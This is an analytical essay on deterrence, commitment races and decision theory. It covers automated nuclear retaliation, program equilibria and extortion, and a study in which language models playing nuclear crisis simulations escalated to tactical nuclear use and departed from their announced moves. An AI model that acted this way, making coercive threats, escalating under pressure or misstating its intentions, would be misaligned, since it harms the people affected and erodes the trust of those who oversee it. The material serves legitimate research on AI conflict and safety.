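Suppose an attacker predicts that large countries will retaliate and small ones won't, and is right 90% of the time. If a small country adopts a policy of retaliating, the attacker will still expect it not to retaliate, and will attack. The country gains nothing from its policy, so functional decision theory agrees with causal decision theory that it shouldn't retaliate. An accuracy above 5/9 is therefore not sufficient. The attacker's prediction also has to be one that would have differed if the defender's policy had.

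Many real predictions depend only partly on the agent's reasoning. A government might judge an adversary by its past behavior, its military preparations and the character of its leaders. These are evidence of how the adversary will reason, but some would have been the same whatever policy it had adopted. MacAskill objects that functional decision theory requires a sharp line between predictions that depend on the agent's reasoning and mere correlations. If the attacker's method of prediction gradually became more sophisticated, the response the theory recommends would change suddenly at some point, for no obvious reason.

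He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators give different answers if the minus sign means the same thing on both, but the same answers in different notation if it means the opposite on the foreign one.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of what would follow if a decision procedure had a different output from its actual one. They call this their theory's main disadvantage compared with causal decision theory. The output of a fixed procedure is a mathematical fact, and Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so we can't simply suppose the output is different and see what changes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians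 reason about unproven conjectures that may turn out to be false. That makes it plausible that a satisfactory account exists, but without one it is hard to say what their theory recommends against an attacker who only partly understands the defender.

### When the attacker chooses a policy too

The attacker could also adopt a policy, such as ignoring all threats. In the analysis so far, only the defender has a policy, and the attacker merely reacts to it.

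Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which they recommend ignoring a threat. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, which would cost her and her victim $1 million each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer doesn't want the secret published, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Victims who follow causal or evidential decision theory are good targets because they would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million. A victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse, so the blackmailer doesn't start the program.

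A policy of refusing to pay can work even if the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects a refuser to pay. If the chance of that mistake is 0.09%, refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of paying. If the chance is above 0.1%, the victim should pay.

This result depends on the blackmailer basing her choice on what she predicts the victim will do. If she instead starts the program whatever she predicts, refusing always costs the victim $1 million and paying costs $1,000, so a victim who follows functional decision theory pays. A blackmailer who could make herself act this way, and whose victims knew it, would collect $1,000 from every such victim.

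The running example has the same structure. The attacker here is the opportunist, with the same payoffs as before. Suppose each side can predict the other perfectly. The attacker can either heed threats and attack only if the defender wouldn't retaliate, or ignore threats and always attack. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| Defender's policy | Attacker heeds threats | Attacker ignores threats |
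|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 10, 0 | 0, −6 |
| Don't retaliate | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |

If the attacker heeds threats, the defender should have a policy of retaliating, which gives it 10 rather than 2. If the attacker ignores threats, restraint is the better policy, because it gives the defender 2 and retaliating gives it 0.

There are two equilibria. In one, the defender would retaliate and the attacker doesn't attack. In the other, the attacker would attack regardless and the defender doesn't retaliate. These lead to the same two outcomes as the equilibria of the original game between the defender and the opportunist, where subgame perfection ruled out the equilibrium with successful deterrence. An agent that chooses policies has given up that test, so deterrence is possible again, but it isn't the only rational outcome.

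If the defender's policy is already fixed, the attacker never does better by ignoring threats than by heeding them. Ignoring threats helps the attacker only if the defender foresees that it will attack regardless and so gives up retaliating. Likewise, a policy of retaliating helps the defender only if the attacker foresees it and doesn't attack. Each therefore wants the other to adjust. The defender gets 10 and the attacker 0 if the attacker adjusts, compared with 2 and 4 if the defender adjusts, and 0 and −6 if neither does.

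Under functional decision theory, the defender has to consider how the attacker's policy would change if the defender's did, and the attacker has to consider the same question about the defender. If each side's policy depends on the other's, neither can answer without first knowing what the other will decide, and the theory has no rule for which of them should adjust.

### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, even if the other side created the danger on purpose. When two of these agents meet, they compete to commit first, because the winner can largely control what the other does.

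An agent commits "first" if it settles its policy before learning the other agent's policy, even if the other agent settled its policy earlier. If a defender thinks carefully about its opponent and discovers that the opponent ignores all threats, the defender will now want to back down. It would have been better off committing before it found out. Agents therefore have a reason to commit early, when they know least about what they are committing to.

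If two agents choose policies without knowing about each other, both may end up with commitments that neither would have chosen after more thought. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. For one, bullying means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which divides things so that the product of the two sides' gains is as large as possible. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

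These standards can conflict. Suppose two parties are dividing 10 units, and the second has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 6.67 and the second 3.33, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If each party insists on the standard that favors it, thinking that it is only refusing to be exploited, their demands add up to 11.67, more than the 10 available.

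Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem. One reason for doubt is that a commitment can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. A driver in a game of Chicken gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is wearing a blindfold. But wearing a blindfold is also a commitment, since it means acting on whatever you already believe. If each driver expects the other to swerve, they will crash.

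*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could easily escape another agent's influence by not simulating that agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might prevent a small conflict from becoming a disaster when two sides' commitments overlapped slightly.

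Requiring a delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it would also help in some cases, because two sides that had announced incompatible commitments would have time to withdraw them. But each side could also try to be the first to refuse to withdraw, and someone would have to enforce the delay.

### Threats and fair refusals

Defenders of functional decision theory have suggested that sensible agents wouldn't race to commit first, because they would respond to an unfair demand the same way no matter when the other side made it. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. You think $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6. You could accept with a probability just below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so they gain nothing by demanding $6. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help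 them either, because you would still accept with the same probability.

This is less destructive than always refusing. If the other person honestly believes that $6 is fair, you reach an agreement about five times out of six. In the disagreement over the two bargaining solutions, the second party could accept the first party's demand for 6.67 with a probability just below 0.75 (5/6.67). On average, the first party would get about 5 and the second about 2.5, whereas both would get nothing if neither gave way.

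A defender could respond to an attack in the same way. As with shared risk, a slightly more than 40% chance of retaliation makes attacking a losing policy for the opportunist. Here the risk doesn't have to come from outside the defender's control, because a defender who follows policies would retaliate if a coin toss required it.

But the defender has to do this even when it knows the attacker will attack regardless. Retaliating 40% of the time is then worth only 1.2, compared with 2 for restraint. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent that responded like this could avoid a commitment race, but says it wouldn't be choosing purely by consequences in his sense. He isn't confident that AI systems will reason this way. Supporters of the approach admit they can't derive it from a general theory of decision.

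Fair refusals also look very much like threats. If you turn down a $6 demand, you lose $4 and the other person loses $6. You harm the other person at a cost to yourself because of what they did, and you adopted the policy to influence them. Announcing that you will refuse is a threat on the usual game-theoretic definition, so someone whose policy is to ignore all threats will demand $6 anyway.

Fair refusals count as threats if we define a threat as an announcement that you will do something you would have no reason to do unless it could influence the other side. If refusing couldn't influence anyone, you would do better to take the $4. The definition does exclude warnings, such as a company telling its supplier that it has found a cheaper one, since the company would switch suppliers anyway.

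A more promising definition of a threat depends on fairness. Someone who refuses anything less than $5 still leaves the other person able to get $5, while someone who refuses anything less than $9 is trying to get more than a fair share. On this view, only the second policy is a threat that people should resist. This works when both sides agree about what is fair, but when they don't, as with the two bargaining solutions, each can regard its own demand as fair and the other's as a threat.

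Deterrence raises the same difficulty. The defender in the running example is only trying to keep the 10 it has when nobody attacks, whereas the blackmailer wants money that belongs to someone else. An attacker could therefore have a policy of resisting extortion but respecting threats made in self-defense. But if two sides are fighting over territory they both consider theirs, each will see its own threats as self-defense and the other's as extortion. To decide who is right, they would need to agree on who was entitled to the territory, and none of the four decision theories can be used to settle that question.

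## Does automating retaliation make a threat credible?

Gauthier, Kavka and the supporters of functional decision theory disagree about what a defender should do after its threat has failed. If a machine retaliates automatically, the defender never faces that decision and chooses only whether to install the machine. Installing it is the better choice whether we judge the act or the policy, because it raises the defender's expected value from 6 to 9 in the running example.

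Automating retaliation doesn't settle whether to judge the act or the policy. If the machine fails to deter an attack, the harm it then does is as pointless as if a person had ordered it. But automation makes the threat easier to believe, because the attacker no longer has to guess how the defender will reason after an attack.

The figure of 9 assumes that the attacker knows about the machine, that nobody can switch it off after an attack, and that it never fires by mistake. The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because the obvious way to prevent a mistaken launch is to let a person stop it, and that person could also stop an intended launch.

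### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest historical case is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called Dead Hand. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear response even if an American strike killed the leaders in the Kremlin. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls it "partially automatic" in an article about Col. Valery Yarynich, the officer whose job was to perfect it.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system worked through a series of checks:

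1. Had someone turned it on?
2. Did a nuclear weapon appear to have hit Soviet soil?
3. Did any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work? If they did, and if somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, because officials who could order a counterattack were presumably still alive.
4. If the links were dead, the system passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

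Accounts differ on whether the Soviet nuclear launch system amounts to automatic retaliation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites it as a real example of automated nuclear launch. But *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an essay by the same two political scientists for the website War on the Rocks, describes it as automatically delegating authority to a lower-level official. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a 2009 *Wired* article, likewise describes one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button.

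On these accounts, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority, but a person still had to decide whether to launch. The Soviet planners may have expected a junior officer in a bunker to be more likely to launch than a political leader, but that officer would have faced the same question as the defender in the example, since the attack would already have happened.

The Soviet government also kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it couldn't deter anyone. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* satirizes this mistake with a doomsday machine that the Soviets have not yet announced. In the running example, a defender with a secret machine gets 5, the same as when it carries out a threat that the attacker disregarded. Without the machine, it would get 6.

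According to *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* in The Citizen, Yarynich gave a different reason for building Perimeter, which was to protect against hasty decisions by the Soviet leaders themselves. If they received an unconfirmed warning of an attack, they could turn the system on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate even if they died. The system could have served this purpose even if it was secret, and it might have made an accidental war less likely. The article is an opinion piece, so it is weaker evidence than the other accounts.

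### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find an automated threat more convincing. They surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024.

All of them read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. In the first version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Respondents then read a second version in which he explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. Some read that Putin would still decide whether to launch, while others read that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The members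 of Parliament read both explicit versions, in random order.

In the first survey, making the threat explicit had a large effect whether or not a machine would carry it out. The share of citizens who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%. Automation added to this effect. On average, people who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear launch 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. They were also more willing to give in, with about 20% strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

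That survey was strongly worded, saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this statement from the second survey. Citizens still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to give in was no longer statistically significant.

The members of Parliament responded differently.

| Average answer from members of Parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
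|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia launches by mistake | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

They thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out the two explicit threats, but support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. So automation made the threat more effective without making it noticeably more credible.

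Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. In the running example, this uncertainty makes no difference, because an opportunist who thinks the chance of retaliation is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 has the same expected payoff as one who is sure it is 0.4. The explanation therefore works only if members dislike uncertainty itself or give the worst outcome more weight than its probability warrants.

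They also suggest that members may have found backing down easier to justify to the public if they could point to an unprecedented machine. This would reduce what they lose by backing down. Suppose an opportunist who backs down loses 1 in public standing. Deterring the opportunist then takes a 50% chance of retaliation, rather than the 40% needed without that loss. If the machine provides an excuse that removes the loss, 40% is enough again, even though the opportunist thinks retaliation is no more likely than before.

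The paper describes the effects, of 9 to 13 percentage points, as meaningful but modest. They were measured from answers to a hypothetical question, in which the threat was meant to protect a conquest. Results might differ for an attack on the threatener's own country, since people may already expect retaliation for that.

### Proving that the machine exists

In the surveys, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on. A real government would have to establish this for itself. Schwartz and Horowitz think a state would be very unlikely to show an enemy the system's source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. Political leaders also dislike giving up control over important decisions, so others have reason to doubt that they have given it up.

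A defending state also has an incentive to lie, because a successful bluff is worth slightly more to it than a real machine (9.2 compared with 9). An attacker who knows this won't simply believe an announcement.

Schwartz and Horowitz list some things that could make a state's claim to have automated retaliation more believable. Spies or intercepted messages might confirm it. The claim is also more plausible from an autocrat known to distrust his own army than from a leader who trusts his. A public announcement would put a leader's reputation at stake, and a state caught bluffing would find it harder to convince others next time.

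They also point out that the target doesn't have to be certain that the machine works. If the opportunist thinks there would be no retaliation without a machine, it stays home when it puts the chance of a working machine above 40%. As with Schelling's shared risks, a much smaller chance is enough if retaliation would be catastrophic. This also makes a real machine less necessary, because a bluff that the target thinks has a small chance of being true could deter just as effectively.

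### The cost of false alarms

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, concluded that the alert was false. As the Irregular Warfare Center recounts, he reported a system malfunction instead of an attack to army headquarters. Perimeter wouldn't have acted on that alert alone, because it also checked for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil. The imaginary Russian system in the surveys would launch on early warning alone, so a similar error could start a war.

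Let f be the chance that a fully automatic system fires when no attack has occurred. Suppose that such a launch is worth 0 to the defender, the same as an answered attack. With the machine in place, only the determined attacker attacks, so there is no attack 90% of the time. The machine is then worth

0.9 × (1 − f) × 10 = 9(1 − f).

The alternative is to leave retaliation to people. Suppose they would retaliate after half of all real attacks and would never act on a false alarm. That would be enough to deter every opportunist who knew it, but suppose a quarter of opportunists underestimate the chance and attack. The overall chance of attack is then 0.2, and the threat is worth

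0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 8.2.

Automation is better only if f is below about 0.09, and this limit falls quickly as retaliation becomes more destructive. These numbers are illustrative, and 9% is not an estimate of acceptable risk for a real nuclear arsenal.

| Value of retaliation to the defender | Highest false-alarm chance at which automation is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9% |
| −30 | 2.2% |
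| −990 | 0.09% |

Both arrangements have a one-in-ten chance of leading to retaliation after a real attack, so the damage in those cases cancels out. That leaves only the mistaken launches to weigh against the extra deterrence. The 0.09% limit on the chance of a mistaken launch covers the whole period in which the threat is in force. If that is 30 years, the yearly chance can be only about one in 34,000.

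It would be hard to show that a system was this reliable. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that there is no data from nuclear wars to train one on. Opponents might also manipulate the data the system receives, so the chance of a false alarm could depend partly on how much someone wanted to cause one. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an outsider could hack an automated system to start a war between two of its enemies.

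The machine does better in this calculation only because of the opportunists who misjudge the people in charge. If the defender could convince them that the chance of retaliation was 50%, they would not attack. The human-run threat would then be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, more than the threat from a machine that never makes a mistake. An officer at the end of an automatic process, as in Perimeter, might achieve something like this if attackers knew about him and he could recognize a false alarm.

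Some governments have already restricted full automation. AI Frontiers reports that Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding in late 2024. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for the major nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to keep human control over any use of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz also favor an agreement, though they think it might be impossible to verify. A state that made such a commitment would find it harder to convince others that it had automated its retaliation.

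### Sharing the decision among allies

Allies could reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by requiring several of them to agree before retaliating. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition of four countries that jointly own their weapons, although no such nuclear coalition exists. The coalition retaliates if at least a set number of countries vote for it. Requiring fewer votes makes retaliation after a real attack more certain but a mistaken launch more likely.

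Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes in 14 situations, which differed in how often each country would vote to retaliate after a real attack and when there had been none. He measured how well each weighting separated real attacks from false alarms, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Equal votes did best, with an average score of 0.93, and leaving the decision to one country did worst, with 0.72.

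To choose a threshold, Aambø subtracted the chance of a mistaken retaliation from the chance of retaliating after a real attack. With equal votes, the difference was usually largest when retaliation required two of the four votes, which he calls majority rule although it is only half. The coalition then retaliated after about 92% of real attacks and in about 12% of cases without one, excluding one situation in which countries did little better than guess.

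A 12% chance of mistaken retaliation is above the 9% limit in the running example. With those averages, the coalition's threat would be worth about 7.9, less than the human-run threat's 8.2. A different threshold can do better. Suppose each country votes to retaliate after 85% of real attacks and in 5% of cases without one, as in the most favorable of Aambø's situations.

| Votes needed | Chance of retaliation after an attack | Chance of retaliation without one | Value to the defenders |
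|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% | 7.33 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 8.88 |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% | 9.02 |
| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% | 9.10 |

Aambø's method gives a threshold of two votes, but the defenders in the example would do best to require all four. Requiring all four still keeps the chance of retaliation above the 40% needed to deter the opportunist. A higher chance would add no deterrence and would leave the defenders worse off when the determined attacker attacks. His method treats missed and mistaken retaliation as equally bad, and he acknowledges that it leaves out the coalition's full payoffs. If deterring the opportunist took a 60% chance of retaliation, requiring all four votes would not deter them, and three would be best.

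Aambø assumes that the countries make their mistakes independently, which he admits is highly unlikely. If all four relied on the same faulty satellite, requiring more votes would give little protection. He also assumes that each country is willing to retaliate, and a voting rule can't create that willingness. If each judged retaliation only by what it would achieve after the attack, all four would vote against it under any threshold above zero.

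### Automating the signal instead of the retaliation

A state could also automate how it shows its resolve and leave the decision to fight to its leaders. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender with either high resolve, which means it would rather fight than give up what the attacker wants, or low resolve, which means it would rather give way. The defender learns its resolve before the attacker decides whether to attack, but the attacker can't observe it directly.

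Military exercises and other costly preparations can show that a defender has high resolve, but only if they cost at least as much as a defender with low resolve would gain by imitating them. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a defender with low resolve values the disputed object at 0.8. It is certain to be attacked if it reveals its low resolve, but has a 40% chance of being left alone if it passes for a defender with high resolve. Imitation is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so a defender with high resolve has to spend at least 0.32 to set itself apart.

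Sawada and colleagues propose that the defender commit itself to a signaling rule before it learns its resolve. A law or an algorithm would then determine what the defender spends in each case. Because a defender with low resolve can't depart from the rule, the signal only has to be visible, rather than too expensive to imitate. The defender can therefore use the cheapest action available, which costs 0.1 in the example.

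If high resolve is more likely than low resolve, the rule with the lowest average spending has the defender spend 0.1 when its resolve is low and nothing when its resolve is high. Spending then signals low resolve, when it would usually signal high resolve. If the chance of high resolve is 0.7, average spending is 0.03 under this rule, compared with 0.07 if the defender spends 0.1 only when its resolve is high. Without a binding rule, average spending would be 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.224.

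The main alternative is to stake the country's reputation. Sawada and colleagues find that this is better for the defender if backing down would do its leaders enough political damage. But the prospect of heavy damage can also lock a defender with low resolve into a war it would rather avoid. If the damage would be too small, the defender may bluff, and attackers will sometimes test it and end up at war with a defender that will fight. When the damage would be that small, the signaling rule leaves the defender better off and makes war less likely.

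The American system of alert levels, DEFCON, has some of the features a rule for automatic retaliation would need. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would immediately notice any reduction in the alert. He also wanted American bombers to stand down as soon as possible because the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An algorithm could similarly order costly preparations, or even fire ammunition where it would hurt nobody.

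A signaling rule lets a defender show a willingness to retaliate that it may really have. The rule can't help the defender in the running example if the attacker already knows that this defender would rather not retaliate.

Even a defender that might have high resolve needs a rule it can't override. Sawada and colleagues leave open what happens if it can, but with their numbers, a defender with low resolve would have a strong incentive to override the reversed rule. Obeying it would mean spending 0.1 to show that it was going to give way. By overriding the rule and spending nothing, the defender would save the 0.1 and gain the 0.32 from passing for one with high resolve.

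## Can an AI system make a threat that others have reason to believe?

A launch mechanism or a signaling rule follows fixed instructions, but an AI system that makes its own decisions would choose after an attack whether to retaliate. An attacker would have to predict that choice, as with a human leader. The attacker might base the prediction on the system's program, its past behavior or how its developer trained it.

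### Programs that read each other

In theory, reading a program can remove all doubt about what it will do. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) defines a version based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004.

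Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get 1. In the program game, each could submit this instead:

```
If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
```

This program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates with copies of itself and defects against any other program. If both players submit it, each gets 3, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program to a 1984 paper by McAfee. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out, so transparency makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

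The other player can check CliqueBot's assurance. But CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it by a single space, even if that program would have cooperated. Andrew Critch and colleagues designed programs that avoid this problem by proving facts about the other program's behavior instead of comparing the text.

The same transparency supports extortion. Suppose both players submit a program that defects unless the two texts are identical. If they are, the first player defects 40% of the time and the second always cooperates. The first player then gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 on average, and the second gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The second player is exploited but would get at most 1 by submitting anything else, so this is also an equilibrium.

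*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of a threat that is costly to carry out. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can spend $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. As when the defender and the attacker both choose policies, one equilibrium favors Alice and another favors Bob. In the first, Bob's program pays because Alice's would otherwise press the button. In the second, Alice's program doesn't press the button because Bob's never pays.

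Alice could demand far more than $1,000. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a general result that players in games with commitments can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what they could guarantee for themselves. Alice can guarantee herself $10,000 by not pressing the button, but Bob can't guarantee himself anything. So the possible equilibria range from Bob keeping all his money to Bob giving all of it to Alice.

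If only one side can predict the other, the more predictable side may have the advantage. Suppose an AI system can predict people perfectly but they can't predict it. People can then make commitments that the system will recognize as real, but the system can't prove to them that its own are.

### From short programs to trained systems

A modern AI system is harder to read than CliqueBot. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers that its developer set through training, and someone who looked through them couldn't tell whether it would retaliate.

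An attacker who could run the system might not need to read it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that decide what to do by simulating their opponents, which works even when the opponents' code is hard to interpret. An attacker with a copy of an AI system could similarly simulate an attack and see how the copy responds. But a developer would be reluctant to hand over a copy, for the same reason a state would keep a launch system's source code secret. The system might also behave differently if it could tell that the attack was simulated.

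The system's past behavior raises the same problem. It may never have faced a real attack, so the evidence would come mostly from tests and from conflicts with much lower stakes.

A developer could try to make retaliation more predictable by training a system to want revenge, as Schwarz imagined an engineer doing. The system would then retaliate willingly, but the developer could still retrain it, replace it with a newer model or restore an earlier version. After an attack, the developer would therefore face the defender's original choice, and the attacker would have to predict what the developer would do.

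Together, these doubts can make the threat fail. Suppose the opportunist thinks there is an 80% chance that the system showed a real disposition to retaliate in tests, a 70% chance that this disposition would last into a real crisis, and a 70% chance that the developer wouldn't interfere. The chance of retaliation is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%, just below the 40% needed to deter the opportunist. If the developer couldn't interfere, the chance would be 56% and the threat would work, but nobody could then stop the system from retaliating by mistake.

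### Frontier models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models make and respond to threats. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

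On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these options, but Payne scored each option numerically. Nuclear alerts and posturing began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850, while full strategic war scored 1,000.

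Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that." The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and stayed at the same level or escalated after the rest.

Some of the 73% of threats that Payne counts as failures may have worked as deterrents. If one side threatens to respond to any further advance and the other stays where it is, Payne counts the threat as a failure, even though it may have prevented an advance. It would also help to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The nearest comparison Payne gives is that opponents de-escalated after 25% of moves at or above the level of nuclear alerts, which is about as often as they did after threats.

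GPT-5.2 made about seven times as many conditional threats as Claude, with nearly the same rate of success.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional threats | 241 | 34 |
| Threats followed by de-escalation | 27% | 29% |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 75.3% | 71.7% |
| Actions more aggressive than announced | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Actions less aggressive than announced | 14.8% | 10.5% |
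| Wins against other models without a deadline | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 |
| Average action score without a deadline | 78 | 187 |
| Average action score with a deadline | 200 | 198 |

Payne argues that GPT-5.2 made its threats hollow by failing to act on them, while Claude's words and actions were more closely aligned. His overall figures don't quite fit this, since GPT-5.2 did what it announced slightly more often than Claude. The models differed more in how they departed from their announcements, with GPT-5.2 usually doing less than it had announced and Claude usually doing more. When Claude took actions scored between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, so an opponent could treat its announcements as a minimum.

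Opponents rated GPT-5.2's announcements "highly credible" 52% of the time and Claude's 51% of the time, which also complicates Payne's account. Payne's explanation is that opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint and took advantage of it. A reputation for keeping one's word doesn't make threats more effective if one has mostly announced restraint.

None of these figures directly measures whether a model carried out a threat after the opponent ignored it. A model can do what it said it would do in the current turn without having to carry out a conditional threat.

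### What changed under deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a known deadline, between turns 12 and 20, when whoever held more territory would win. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Opponents rated its resolve highly credible 43% of the time without a deadline and 67% of the time with one.

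In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced. On turn 18 it announced a move scored 350 and made one scored 80. On turn 19 Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign scored 725. The simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and it replaced the nuclear campaign with full strategic war. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose full strategic war in any game, whereas Gemini did once.

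Payne suggests that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this training. He acknowledges that he can't confirm this from outside the company, and he also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. In one scenario with a deadline, the model learned that its enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever hesitated would be destroyed. Even so, the change in GPT-5.2's behavior is a reason not to predict what a system will do in a crisis from what it does when it has plenty of time.

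These games don't show whether the models judge acts or policies. In another game, GPT-5.2 justified using nuclear weapons on the last turn by saying it was behind and had no later turn to recover in. That is an act-level reason, because under Payne's rules the side that chose the more aggressive move generally gained territory, so escalating could still win the game. The defender in the running example has no such reason to retaliate.

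The same applies to an earlier tournament by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Google's Gemini retaliated against players who defected, while OpenAI's models mostly kept cooperating. But when the game continues, retaliating may change what the other player does next. A better test would put a model in the last round of a game after its threat had failed, when retaliating could only leave it worse off. If the model still retaliated, that would suggest it was following a policy or had developed a preference for revenge.

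Simulated games also can't show what a system would do if it controlled real weapons, or whether a government would believe its threats. The models were playing characters, and Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. With only 21 games, a few unusual ones could skew the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the study, and Payne expected newer versions might behave differently.

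### Surrogate goals

If AI systems do make threats, some will fail. Some researchers have looked for ways to make failed threats less harmful without changing who gives way. One method is to give an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal for others to threaten instead of what it really cares about, as Tobias Baumann explains in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this method in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies how to reduce suffering, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named it a year later.

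*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent handles his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could have his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertising. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

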